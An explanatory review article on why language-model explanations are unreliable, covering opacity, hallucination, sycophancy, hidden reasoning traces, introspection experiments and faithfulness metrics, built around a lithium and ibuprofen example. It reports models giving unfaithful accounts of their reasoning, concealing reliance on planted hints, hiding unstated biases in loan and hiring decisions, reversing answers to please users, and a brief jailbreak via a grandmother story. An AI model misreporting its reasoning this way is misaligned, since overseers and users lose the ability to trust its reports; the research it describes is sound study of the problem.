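# Why explanations written by language models can be unreliable: opacity, hallucination, sycophancy and undisclosed training data

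## What makes an explanation reliable

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them to get explanations, meaning text that answers a "why" or "how" question. Four limits affect how far a reader can rely on these explanations. The models are opaque, which means that users, and often developers, cannot see which computation produced an answer. The text may contain hallucinations, which are fluent statements presented as fact that are false or unsupported. Answers also tend to favour what the user believes or wants to hear over what is correct, which is called sycophancy. Finally, developers disclose little about their training data, so a statement's provenance, the record of which documents it came from, is usually missing.

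### Three things to explain

A patient who takes lithium for bipolar disorder might ask a chatbot why she should avoid ibuprofen. Her question is about the world, and she can check the answer in a pharmacology textbook. If she then asks why the chatbot advised her against ibuprofen, she is asking for a self-explanation, a model's account in ordinary language of why it gave an answer, which a textbook can't confirm. She might also paste in an alert from her pharmacy's prescription software and ask what triggered it. The model then has to explain another system's decision, perhaps with only the alert to go on.

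The answers to all three requests could be nearly the same paragraph about kidneys, but each needs different evidence. Testing the model's self-explanation requires experiments on the model, while testing the account of the alert requires access to the pharmacy software. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between work on a model's inner mechanisms and work that accounts for a single output.

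### How a model produces the text

A language model follows the same procedure whatever the user wants explained. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023) describes such a model as a predictor of conditional probabilities. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which may be a character, a word or some other string. In training, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Repeating this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more produces a general-purpose next-word predictor.

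Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and developers use their judgments as a reward signal, which makes the kind of answer people prefer more likely.

When a user types a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software selects one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a conversation c and an answer made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is

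P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × P(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂) × …

Every factor depends on c, the whole conversation. If the patient has mentioned taking ibuprofen for years, this can affect every word of the reply. Selection usually involves chance (sampling), so asking the same question again can produce a different answer and explanation.

Some systems generate a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the answer. For a sum about apples, the trace might state that John has five, gives away two, and has three left. The same predictor generates both the trace and the answer. The trace becomes part of the context, so it can influence the answer, but Atakishiyev and colleagues consider it unclear whether a model's output is faithful to the reasoning it displays.

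The basic loop neither looks up documents nor logs reasons. Developers can attach a search tool that adds retrieved text to the context, but finding the reasons by examining the model itself is harder. In 2023, Liao and Wortman Vaughan knew of no technique that gave a complete picture of a model's knowledge or the reasoning behind its output. In *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues still called self-explanations "questionably faithful", partly because Sarkar had argued that a model generates a self-explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about that process.

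### What a correct answer about lithium contains

Lithium has a narrow margin of safety. The US Food and Drug Administration's label for the drug, *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (revised December 2018), gives a therapeutic range of 0.8 to 1.2 milliequivalents per litre of blood serum and a toxic range that starts at 1.5. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID). According to the label, NSAIDs reduce blood flow through the kidneys, so the kidneys clear less lithium and its level in the blood rises. *Facts and myths about the use of lithium for bipolar disorder* (2023), an expert consensus paper, states that the body does not metabolise lithium and removes it almost entirely through the kidneys. *Lithium in Bipolar Disorder* (2026), a review, estimates that the first part of the kidney tubule reabsorbs 60–80% of the filtered lithium, because the tubule handles lithium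 much as it handles sodium.

*Towards a Safe and Effective Lithium Therapeutic Range for Older Adults* (2026), a systematic review of treatment in older adults, reports an analysis in which NSAIDs were associated with an average rise in lithium levels of 0.121 millimoles per litre (for lithium, the same number in milliequivalents). A rise of that size would not take a patient from 1.2 to 1.5, although one person's level could rise by more than the average. The FDA accordingly advises more frequent blood tests and, where the results call for it, a lower dose of lithium. It does not list ibuprofen as a contraindication. The patient's question is therefore based on a slightly stronger rule than the one on the label, and a good answer would correct this, keep the warning and refer her to her prescriber.

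Specialists disagree about where in the kidney tubule NSAIDs affect lithium. *Long-Term Lithium Therapy* (2023) places the effect in the far part, while *Treatment of lithium intoxication* (2015) places it in the near part. A chatbot answer that presents either site as settled overstates the evidence. An answer that attributes the effect to competition for a liver enzyme is made up, because the body does not metabolise lithium.

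### Four properties of a reliable explanation

Accuracy means that what the explanation says about the world is true. The liver enzyme fails this test.

An explanation of a system's behaviour is faithful if it names the factors that produced that behaviour. The chatbot might cite a clinical guideline as the reason for its advice. Even if the guideline exists and supports the advice, the explanation is unfaithful if the model would have generated the same words without it. The same standard applies to an explanation of why the pharmacy's software produced its alert.

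A reader can check an explanation when she can trace its claims to sources she can identify and read. A model's reply about ibuprofen might be based on a drug label or a forum post. If nobody can tell which, she cannot judge its authority, even if the reply is true.

The last property of a reliable explanation is that it does not depend on what the listener hopes to hear. The patient's long-term ibuprofen use is relevant, and a doctor would want to know her lithium levels over that time, so her mention of it may properly change the details of an answer. But the answer should not soften the warning just because she would prefer that.

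Researchers who test chatbots on drug interactions already measure some of these properties separately. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, Ordak, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots 20 published cases in May 2025. They assessed separately whether each chatbot recognised the interaction, whether it explained the mechanism correctly, and whether the sources it cited were real and current. In early 2023, Juhi, Pipil and colleagues (2023), in *The Capability of ChatGPT in Predicting and Explaining Common Drug-Drug Interactions*, asked the free version of ChatGPT a question a patient might ask, "why should I not take X and Y together?", about 40 pairs of drugs. Two pharmacologists judged 39 of the answers correct but only 17 of those conclusive, which shows how much a single verdict of "correct" can leave out. That version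 is long out of date and its scores have only historical interest, but one pair of answers is still relevant to independence. ChatGPT wrongly answered the neutral question "can I take X and Y together?", then reversed itself when the next question presupposed a danger. The presupposition happened to lead to the right answer in this case, but a different one could lead to a wrong answer.

### Plausibility

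Sounding right is different from each of the four properties. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding, and faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. Plausibility is thus a relation between a text and its reader, who can judge it without knowing anything about the model.

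Their main example is a hypothetical model that developers adapt to medical records to predict a patient's risk of epilepsy. The model's explanation cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels. Because these factors sound medically sensible, a physician accepts the prediction without further scrutiny. In fact, the prediction depends on the number of days since the last appointment, or on the day of the week.

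Agarwal and colleagues also report a real exchange in which GPT-3.5 refused to give instructions for making an incendiary weapon and, in its explanation, listed the weapon's name among the important words. The model complied when the same request was placed in a story about a deceased grandmother. The researchers conclude that the word had not been the basis of the refusal. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because the word may have mattered in the first request and lost its effect in the second. But the exchange does show that the explanation did not help predict the model's next response.

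Agarwal and colleagues trace the imbalance to training. A model that learns from trillions of tokens of human writing will produce explanations that resemble human ones. Human raters then reward answers that seem coherent, but they cannot see the model's computation, so they cannot reward explanations for matching it. Agarwal and colleagues present this as an argument about incentives and do not measure the effect, but the argument follows closely from how post-training works.

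They conclude that plausibility should come first in education, because not every user needs faithfulness. A student who asks for the value of 5! (five factorial) benefits from seeing 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, whatever the model did internally. But the student is asking about mathematics, not about the model, so she needs the explanation to be accurate. An equally plausible derivation with a wrong step would serve her badly.

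Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a lay reader may find a medical explanation convincing because of its technical vocabulary, while a doctor would notice the flawed reasoning or invented content. In the lithium case, the person who most needs the explanation is also the least able to recognize a bad one.

The table matches each limit to the property it mainly damages.

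| Limit | Property it mainly damages | What may happen in the lithium conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Faithfulness | The chatbot names a guideline as its reason, and nothing shows that the guideline played a part |
| Hallucination | Accuracy | The reply describes an invented mechanism, such as a liver enzyme |
| Sycophancy | Independence from the listener's hopes | The warning softens after the patient mentions years of ibuprofen use |
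| Undisclosed training data | Checkability | The reply repeats a source that nobody can identify |

The matches are approximate. An invented reference makes an explanation harder to check as well as less accurate, and a warning softened to please a patient may end up false.

### Matching trust to trustworthiness

In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues (2024) argue that when readers cannot inspect a chatbot's computation or data, judging it indirectly, as people judge experts, is harder than it looks. They treat trust as an attitude of the user and trustworthiness as a property of the system. A trustworthy system is competent at its task and signals what it can and cannot do. Ideally, the user's trust rises and falls with the system's trustworthiness.

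Their argument begins with a layperson facing two experts who disagree. She cannot follow a climate model, but she can use indirect signs that the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed: the quality of each expert's arguments, agreement with other experts, standing among them, track record, and interests or biases. A chatbot's opacity weakens several of these signs. Passing medical and legal examinations is a track record of a kind, but a chatbot's reliability probably varies with how well its training data covered a subject, and users cannot find out what the data covered. Hidden data also conceals bias. Other experts cannot vouch for a chatbot as a technician can vouch for a thermometer. Technicians understand thermometers, but even specialists struggle to explain why a particular prompt draws a particular response from a model.

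Fluency, however, invites trust. The interface is simple, the sentences are easy to follow, and the chatbot writes as "I", so its output resembles testimony, in which one person tells another something. Some philosophers hold that people are entitled to believe intelligible testimony unless they have a reason to doubt it. Others require positive reasons for belief, which a speaker seems to supply by being articulate and consistent. Chatbot output can meet both standards whether or not it is true. In March 2023, Heersmink and colleagues asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, and it answered 1815. Nothing in the sentence itself indicated the error, though anyone who knew that Leonardo died in 1519 would catch it.

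One of their own tests shows how easily the kinds of explanation can be confused. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, attributed its summary of a book partly to online articles and essays, but did not identify them when asked. Heersmink and colleagues take it as clear that the summary drew on such material. But Bard's statement about its sources was a self-explanation, which nobody outside Google could verify.

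In reply to the objection that human minds are opaque too, they argue that opacity becomes a problem when the indirect signs of reliability also fail. Users can still compare an answer with what they already know and with other sources, and the lithium patient can check the drug label. Developers could help by attaching source material and indications of confidence, though this would make conversation somewhat less easy.

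The argument is conceptual, and experiments on readers would be needed to test whether fluent prose inflates trust. Its examples come from 2023 chatbots, whose errors are weak evidence about current systems. The part about opacity does not depend on those errors, because users of a more accurate model with equally secret training data would be just as unable to tell which subjects it handles well. Heersmink and colleagues also conclude that opacity makes the systems themselves less trustworthy, but this depends on counting the ability to signal one's limits as part of trustworthiness. Someone who equates trustworthiness with competence can reject that conclusion and still accept that users have no good way to decide how much to trust these systems.

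## Opacity: explanations that are not records of the computation

A patient taking lithium who asks a chatbot why it advised her against ibuprofen gets a fluent reply, but she cannot check it against the computation that produced the advice. This is partly a technical problem, because even developers cannot read a model's parameters the way they would read a program. Companies make checking harder when they keep the parameters private and when they hide or summarise the reasoning traces.

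### Parameters without labels

A small model has several billion parameters, or weights, and a large one has hundreds of billions. Nobody writes these numbers by hand, and none is labelled with its function. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that a model's strategies for solving problems lie in the billions of computations it performs for every word, and that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

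Researchers can recover some of a model's computation. They record its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a text, and look for patterns that correlate with recognisable concepts. They can also change a pattern and see how this affects the output. Anthropic compares its own tools to a microscope and says they reveal only part of what happens.

Work of this kind needs access to the weights, which companies often refuse to outsiders. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an Anthropic experiment on Claude but could not repeat it directly, because the model is not accessible outside Anthropic. They instead used four open-weight models, which anyone can download, so Claude might still behave differently. Even with the weights, code and training data, all of which the research institute AI2 publishes for its OLMo models, researchers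 still have to run experiments to find out why OLMo gave a particular answer.

### Reasoning traces that users do not see

A reasoning trace is already in ordinary language, but it doesn't avoid these obstacles because it is generated text too. *What is reasoning* uses gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as an example. A marker in the model's output opens a channel for analysis, and the software separates the words that follow from the final answer. Whoever runs the software can choose whether to pass those words on.

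Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not show developers their models' raw reasoning. Willison (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, reported in August that all three return it in encrypted form. Anthropic's documentation, as of July 2026, states that the text developers see is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". Many Claude models leave out even the summary unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also offers summaries but not the raw reasoning tokens. Vercel, which sells access to other companies' models, documents the same summary option for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

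Raw traces are available from open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how people who host gpt-oss can return its trace to users, and says that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for now.

Some closed models used to show more of their thinking. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. At first this changed little, because only around 5% of traces were long enough to trigger summarization, according to an earlier Anthropic statement quoted in the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*. The documentation of July 2026 makes no exception for short traces. Google also switched to summaries, and Drew, in *Will Chains of Thought Stay Readable for Long?*, reported a backlash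 from its users. Companies have a commercial motive to hide traces, because a competitor can use them to train a cheaper model.

Publishing the raw trace might help users less than they expect. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says that most people cannot understand raw traces, and that DeepSeek-R1 produces 30 pages for a simple planning problem. He and his colleagues also point out that a trace can look like human scratch work without serving the same purpose. If they are right, a summary is a tidier version of a trace that may not record the computation.

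### A new answer in place of a memory

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that asking the model afterwards does not help either. When the patient asks the chatbot to explain its advice, the software runs the model again on the conversation, which now includes the advice and her new question, and produces text that suits the request. A real explanation of how the advice came about would have to draw on the training data, parameters or activations that produced it. If the model has no access to that information while it generates the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect it.

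Sarkar argues that asking for an answer and an explanation together, as in "What is the capital of France? Explain your answer", may change the answer and improve its justification, but the explanation still has no connection to the model's mechanism. Sarkar proposes the word "exoplanation" for such text because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe.

His example of the harm is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that the case was real and that they could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis. This answer came from the same process as the invented cases, so it was no more reliable.

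Sarkar thinks such text can still be useful. Someone who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula mostly needs to know what the formula does, and a model can explain that without describing its own workings. He also thinks that a list of arguments for and against an answer can help users think critically, provided the software first makes clear that the list does not explain the model's behaviour.

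The argument depends on the condition about access. O stays in the conversation, and the model computes activations for each word of O when it processes that conversation, so some information about how O arose could carry over into E. Even without such access, E might name the right factors, as an outsider might by guessing from the conversation. The patient would then have a faithful explanation, but no more reason to believe it than if a well-informed stranger had written it.

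### What introspection experiments found

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the special way people know their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face or words. If a model has anything similar, its reports about itself should contain information that an outside observer could not infer.

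*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. The researchers trained a model on questions about its own behaviour, such as whether its reply to a given prompt would be an odd or an even number, then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3 70B had an accuracy advantage of 17% over GPT-4o in predicting Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o is the more capable model, so it should have predicted at least as well if the training examples contained everything useful. When the researchers altered a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions shifted to match.

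Before the special training, the models predicted themselves about as well as someone who always guesses the most common response. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%, but the method failed when the behaviour was a long output, such as a story. The questions were also only about what a model would do, not why. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might answer by internally computing its response to the imagined prompt and reporting a property of that response. In the lithium case, a chatbot that did this would predict its own advice without identifying what caused it.

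*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports a negative result on a different task. Models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and the researchers compared these judgments with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgments tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

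At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models could detect concepts injected into their activations. To obtain a pattern for text in capital letters, for example, he recorded Claude's activations on such a text and subtracted those on a control text. He then added the pattern to the model's activations during a conversation about whether it could detect injected thoughts. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, noticing the injection and identifying the concept about 20% of the time when he chose the right layer and strength. They reported the injection before it had affected their output enough to reveal the concept. Lindsey warns that the models usually fail, and that they may have made up further details, such as a remark that the injected thought felt "overly intense".

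In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense. In the next turn, Claude called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the activations just before that word, Claude accepted it as intended. Claude's report on its earlier output therefore depended on activations from before that output, information that Sarkar's argument assumes the model lacks. Even with this information, Claude was wrong to accept the word as intended, because Lindsey had inserted it.

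Singh and colleagues dispute how much the injection experiments show. When there is an injection, "someone changed my activations" and "something unusual is going on" are both true, so a correct report does not show which one the model detected. They added trials that used the wording of the prompt to push the model toward a concept, without an injection. The four open-weight models they tested often reported an injection anyway. This is consistent with a general sensitivity to anything unusual, though nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the same holds for Claude.

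Sarkar's claim is therefore too strong as a statement about what is possible, but it holds up better as advice to users. In the most favourable experiment, the best models succeeded only about one time in five, under artificial conditions, and the task was to notice a concept rather than explain why they had given an answer. The patient still has no way to tell whether an explanation is grounded.

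### Adding in one way and describing another

Checking a model's explanation of its own computation requires tracing that computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Claude model, on a set of simple tasks that included 36 + 59. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model combined features that calculated with something like a lookup table, which had an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

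That explanation is accurate as a lesson in arithmetic, and a pupil could use it to get 95, but it is unfaithful as an account of how the model got its answer because it leaves out the lookup table. Presumably the model had learned to describe addition from human writing, which often describes carrying digits and contains nothing about how Haiku adds.

In another case, the researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ran forwards like any other, passing through the value 0.8 and arriving at 4. The tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced 0.8 because that value leads to 4.

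Barez and colleagues also describe mismatches that a careful reader can spot without tracing the model's computation. A model finding the perimeter of a triangle may miscalculate the longest side as 16 instead of 13, then add 13 to the other two sides a few lines later. The final answer is right, but it cannot have come from the written steps. The addition case is harder to catch because its explanation has no visible flaw.

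### Planted hints

Circuit tracing requires access to a model's weights and a great deal of labour, but researchers can also test explanations just by asking the model questions. They ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the stated reasoning mentions it.

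Turpin and colleagues made this approach well known in 2023. They arranged a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now outdated, often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the order of the options.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six types of hint. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions cases in which a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hints in the question, although its answer followed one. Even so, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned planted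 cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training.

In a later and much larger experiment, models acknowledged hints more often. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) put 498 questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. The hints included attributing the wrong answer to a Stanford professor and telling the model that it had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. In 69.7% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size did not explain the differences, since QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which both have 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

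For DeepSeek-R1, the only model in both experiments, Young found an acknowledgment rate of 74.8%, while Chen and colleagues had found 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the hosted model may have changed between the experiments. A second way of scoring the same traces shows how much the rate depends on the definition. Software searched the traces for telltale phrases, and a panel of three language models judged only those in which it found none.

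| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

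The gap is largest for the professor. Nearly every trace mentions him, but a trace can mention his opinion and then present the choice as the result of independent reasoning. Whether that counts as an honest account depends partly on the definition, so a single percentage for "faithfulness" means little without the rule used to classify the traces.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also objects to the whole method, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the hint leads a model to reconsider option C, and the model then finds an argument that settles its answer. A chain of thought that reports only the argument would fail the test, although it accurately describes much of what happened. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that hint tests can overstate the problem, but they answer that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still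 dangerous, and in the cases these tests count, the unmentioned hint was enough to change the answer.

### What the answer leaves out

Most people read the answer and not the trace, and the hint appears far less often in the answer. Young searched both texts for keywords such as "professor" or "grader". Averaged over the 12 models, about 87.5% of the traces contained a keyword for the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the visible answers. For the largest gpt-oss model, 93.0% of the traces and none of the answers contained one. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-R1, at 95.5% of traces and 72.5% of answers.

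*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion analysis, sorts a slightly different set of 10,506 cases by where the keywords appeared. They were in both the trace and the answer in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. In the remaining 11.8%, neither contained a keyword, so reading the trace as well as the answer would not have helped.

Young interprets the difference between traces and answers as suppression, but the method may account for part of it. Traces often run to thousands of tokens, so a keyword has many more chances to appear in them. The prompt also told the model to select exactly one answer, which encourages a short reply without reasons. An answer of one letter and one sentence leaves out nearly everything, including the hint. The method is less likely to explain the differences between models, since all of them received the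 same instructions and DeepSeek-R1 still mentioned the hint in most of its answers.

These were all open-weight models with readable traces. If closed models behave similarly, the trace would be the text most likely to mention the hint, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold it. Their users would see the mention only if the summary included it.

### Factors that nobody planted

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that affect a model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning, even when no one has planted a hint. They had seven models decide on applications for jobs, loans and university admission. A separate language model read a few of the applications and proposed characteristics that might matter, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. Software then produced two versions of each application, one that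 brought out a proposed characteristic and one that removed it.

The researchers reported an "unverbalized bias" if the change shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the reasoning cited the characteristic in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. They use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer and assessed two versions of an application with identical finances, which differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one version, describing the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved those that mentioned a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion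 in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

Most of the other effects were of similar size. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured female candidates without mentioning this in their explanations, and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people. The differences were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points. The factor would rarely decide the outcome for any one applicant, but it would noticeably affect the overall results at a company that screens thousands of people.

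To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed another model to apply certain biases secretly. Their software caught 85% of these and wrongly flagged none of the biases that the model stated openly. The method's main weakness is that the rewritten applications may differ in more than the intended characteristic. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed characteristics for this reason, but some faulty ones may have passed. Whether a model has cited a factor can also be unclear. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant, and the researchers counted that as citing it.

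### Reasons and rationalisations

A rejected applicant who reads that her debts are too high for her income will assume that this was the reason and that paying off some debt would help. She cannot rely on this, because the model in the loan experiment wrote a financial justification for either decision. Even a good justification is therefore weak evidence of what caused the decision, since the same sentence could be the actual reason or a rationalisation produced afterwards.

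She also cannot tell when the decision would change. She could predict this from an explanation that named every important factor. If the explanation leaves one out, her predictions may still be right most of the time, since even an incomplete self-explanation can carry some information about the model's behaviour, but they will fail when the missing factor varies. Similarly, if the lithium patient's mention of long-term ibuprofen use affected the advice but the explanation cites only a guideline, she could ask again without that detail and unexpectedly get a different answer.

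Researchers make the same assumption as the applicant. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought and had GPT-4o classify what each paper claimed about them. In 21.7%, a central claim depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's actual reasoning. Among medical papers the share was 14 of 35, though the small sample and automatic classifier leave a wide margin of error. They still consider chains of thought useful for communication and for monitoring models, but they ask anyone who presents one as an explanation to also report a test of whether the answer depended on it.

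## Measuring the faithfulness of self-explanations

Suppose the chatbot explains that it advised the lithium patient against ibuprofen because ibuprofen is an NSAID, and NSAIDs reduce blood flow through the kidneys. If that was the reason, it should also advise her against naproxen, which is another NSAID, but not against paracetamol, which isn't one. She can test this by asking about each drug in a new conversation. If the chatbot warns her against paracetamol just as firmly, the stated reason cannot fully explain its advice.

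A counterfactual test of faithfulness gives the model a slightly changed version of an input, called a counterfactual, and checks whether the answer changed and whether the explanation implied that it would. Planted-hint experiments are one version of this test.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates faithfulness with a character named Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. Asked why Jordan stayed, a model might choose "to be helpful". If the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might switch to "to take credit", and a faithful explanation would then mention the secrecy. If adding the word doesn't change the answer, a faithful explanation should not give it as a reason. Tests that cover only cases where the answer changed miss this second requirement, so a model could pass them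 by mentioning every word of the question.

### Predicting the next answer

As models improve, they follow planted hints less often, which leaves researchers with fewer cases to examine. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next.

A model first answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer. It has to predict how the first model will answer a similar question, in which the patient is, say, ten years older. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then put the similar question to the first model and score both predictions. The result is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

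NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% of the time with it, NSG is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The explanation has removed 30% of the predictor's errors. NSG divides the gain in accuracy by the original error rate because a predictor that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve. An NSG of 1 means the explanation made prediction perfect, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative value means it made prediction worse.

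Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Every question had two possible answers, such as whether a cancer came back, whether an employee would leave, or whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. Five models served as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results. For six of the datasets, they formed the pairs from existing records that differed in at most two features. Software that edits one feature at a time can produce impossible people, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

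Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors. NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows a selection of the models, and its last column gives the share of explanations after which all five predictors were wrong.

| Model | Predictor accuracy without explanation | Predictor accuracy with explanation | NSG | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
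| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Even with the explanation, predictors got between 18% and 30% of the answers wrong, depending on the model. NSG varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% on questions about diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, it was −30.4% on the dilemmas, so predictors would have been more accurate without the model's explanations.

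A model's explanations can be a fairly good guide to its behaviour even when its answers are often wrong. Gemma 3 4B had the highest NSG, yet on the six datasets with known answers it was right 52.6% of the time on average, barely better than a coin toss. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations were more helpful when it rated its confidence as high, raising predictor accuracy by 16.8 percentage points, against 8.9 when it rated its confidence as medium. Across all the models, however, high-confidence answers were no more likely to be correct than medium-confidence ones.

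Short explanations also helped predictors more than raw reasoning traces did, at least for the Qwen 3 models, whose full traces are available. Predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant parts of the traces, which averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations. When companies withhold the traces of closed models, users who want to predict a model's behavior may therefore lose less than they would expect.

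### Explanations borrowed from another model

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations are especially helpful to a predictor, or whether any sensible explanation would help as much. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five families, with an advantage in NSG ranging from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5.

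In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's listed low pay, a junior post, age and education. In the changed version, the employee had more education and had stayed longer, and the two models gave different answers. All five predictors predicted a model's answer correctly when they had that model's own explanation and incorrectly when they had the other model's.

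Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which fits the more favourable introspection experiments. The Gemma 3 models write no reasoning trace, so the advantage of their own explanations over other models' cannot come from rereading a trace. But the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations, which therefore gave almost nine tenths of the benefit. In the other four families, they gave an even larger share. Another capable model could infer most of what a predictor learns from a self-explanation, using just the question and the answer.

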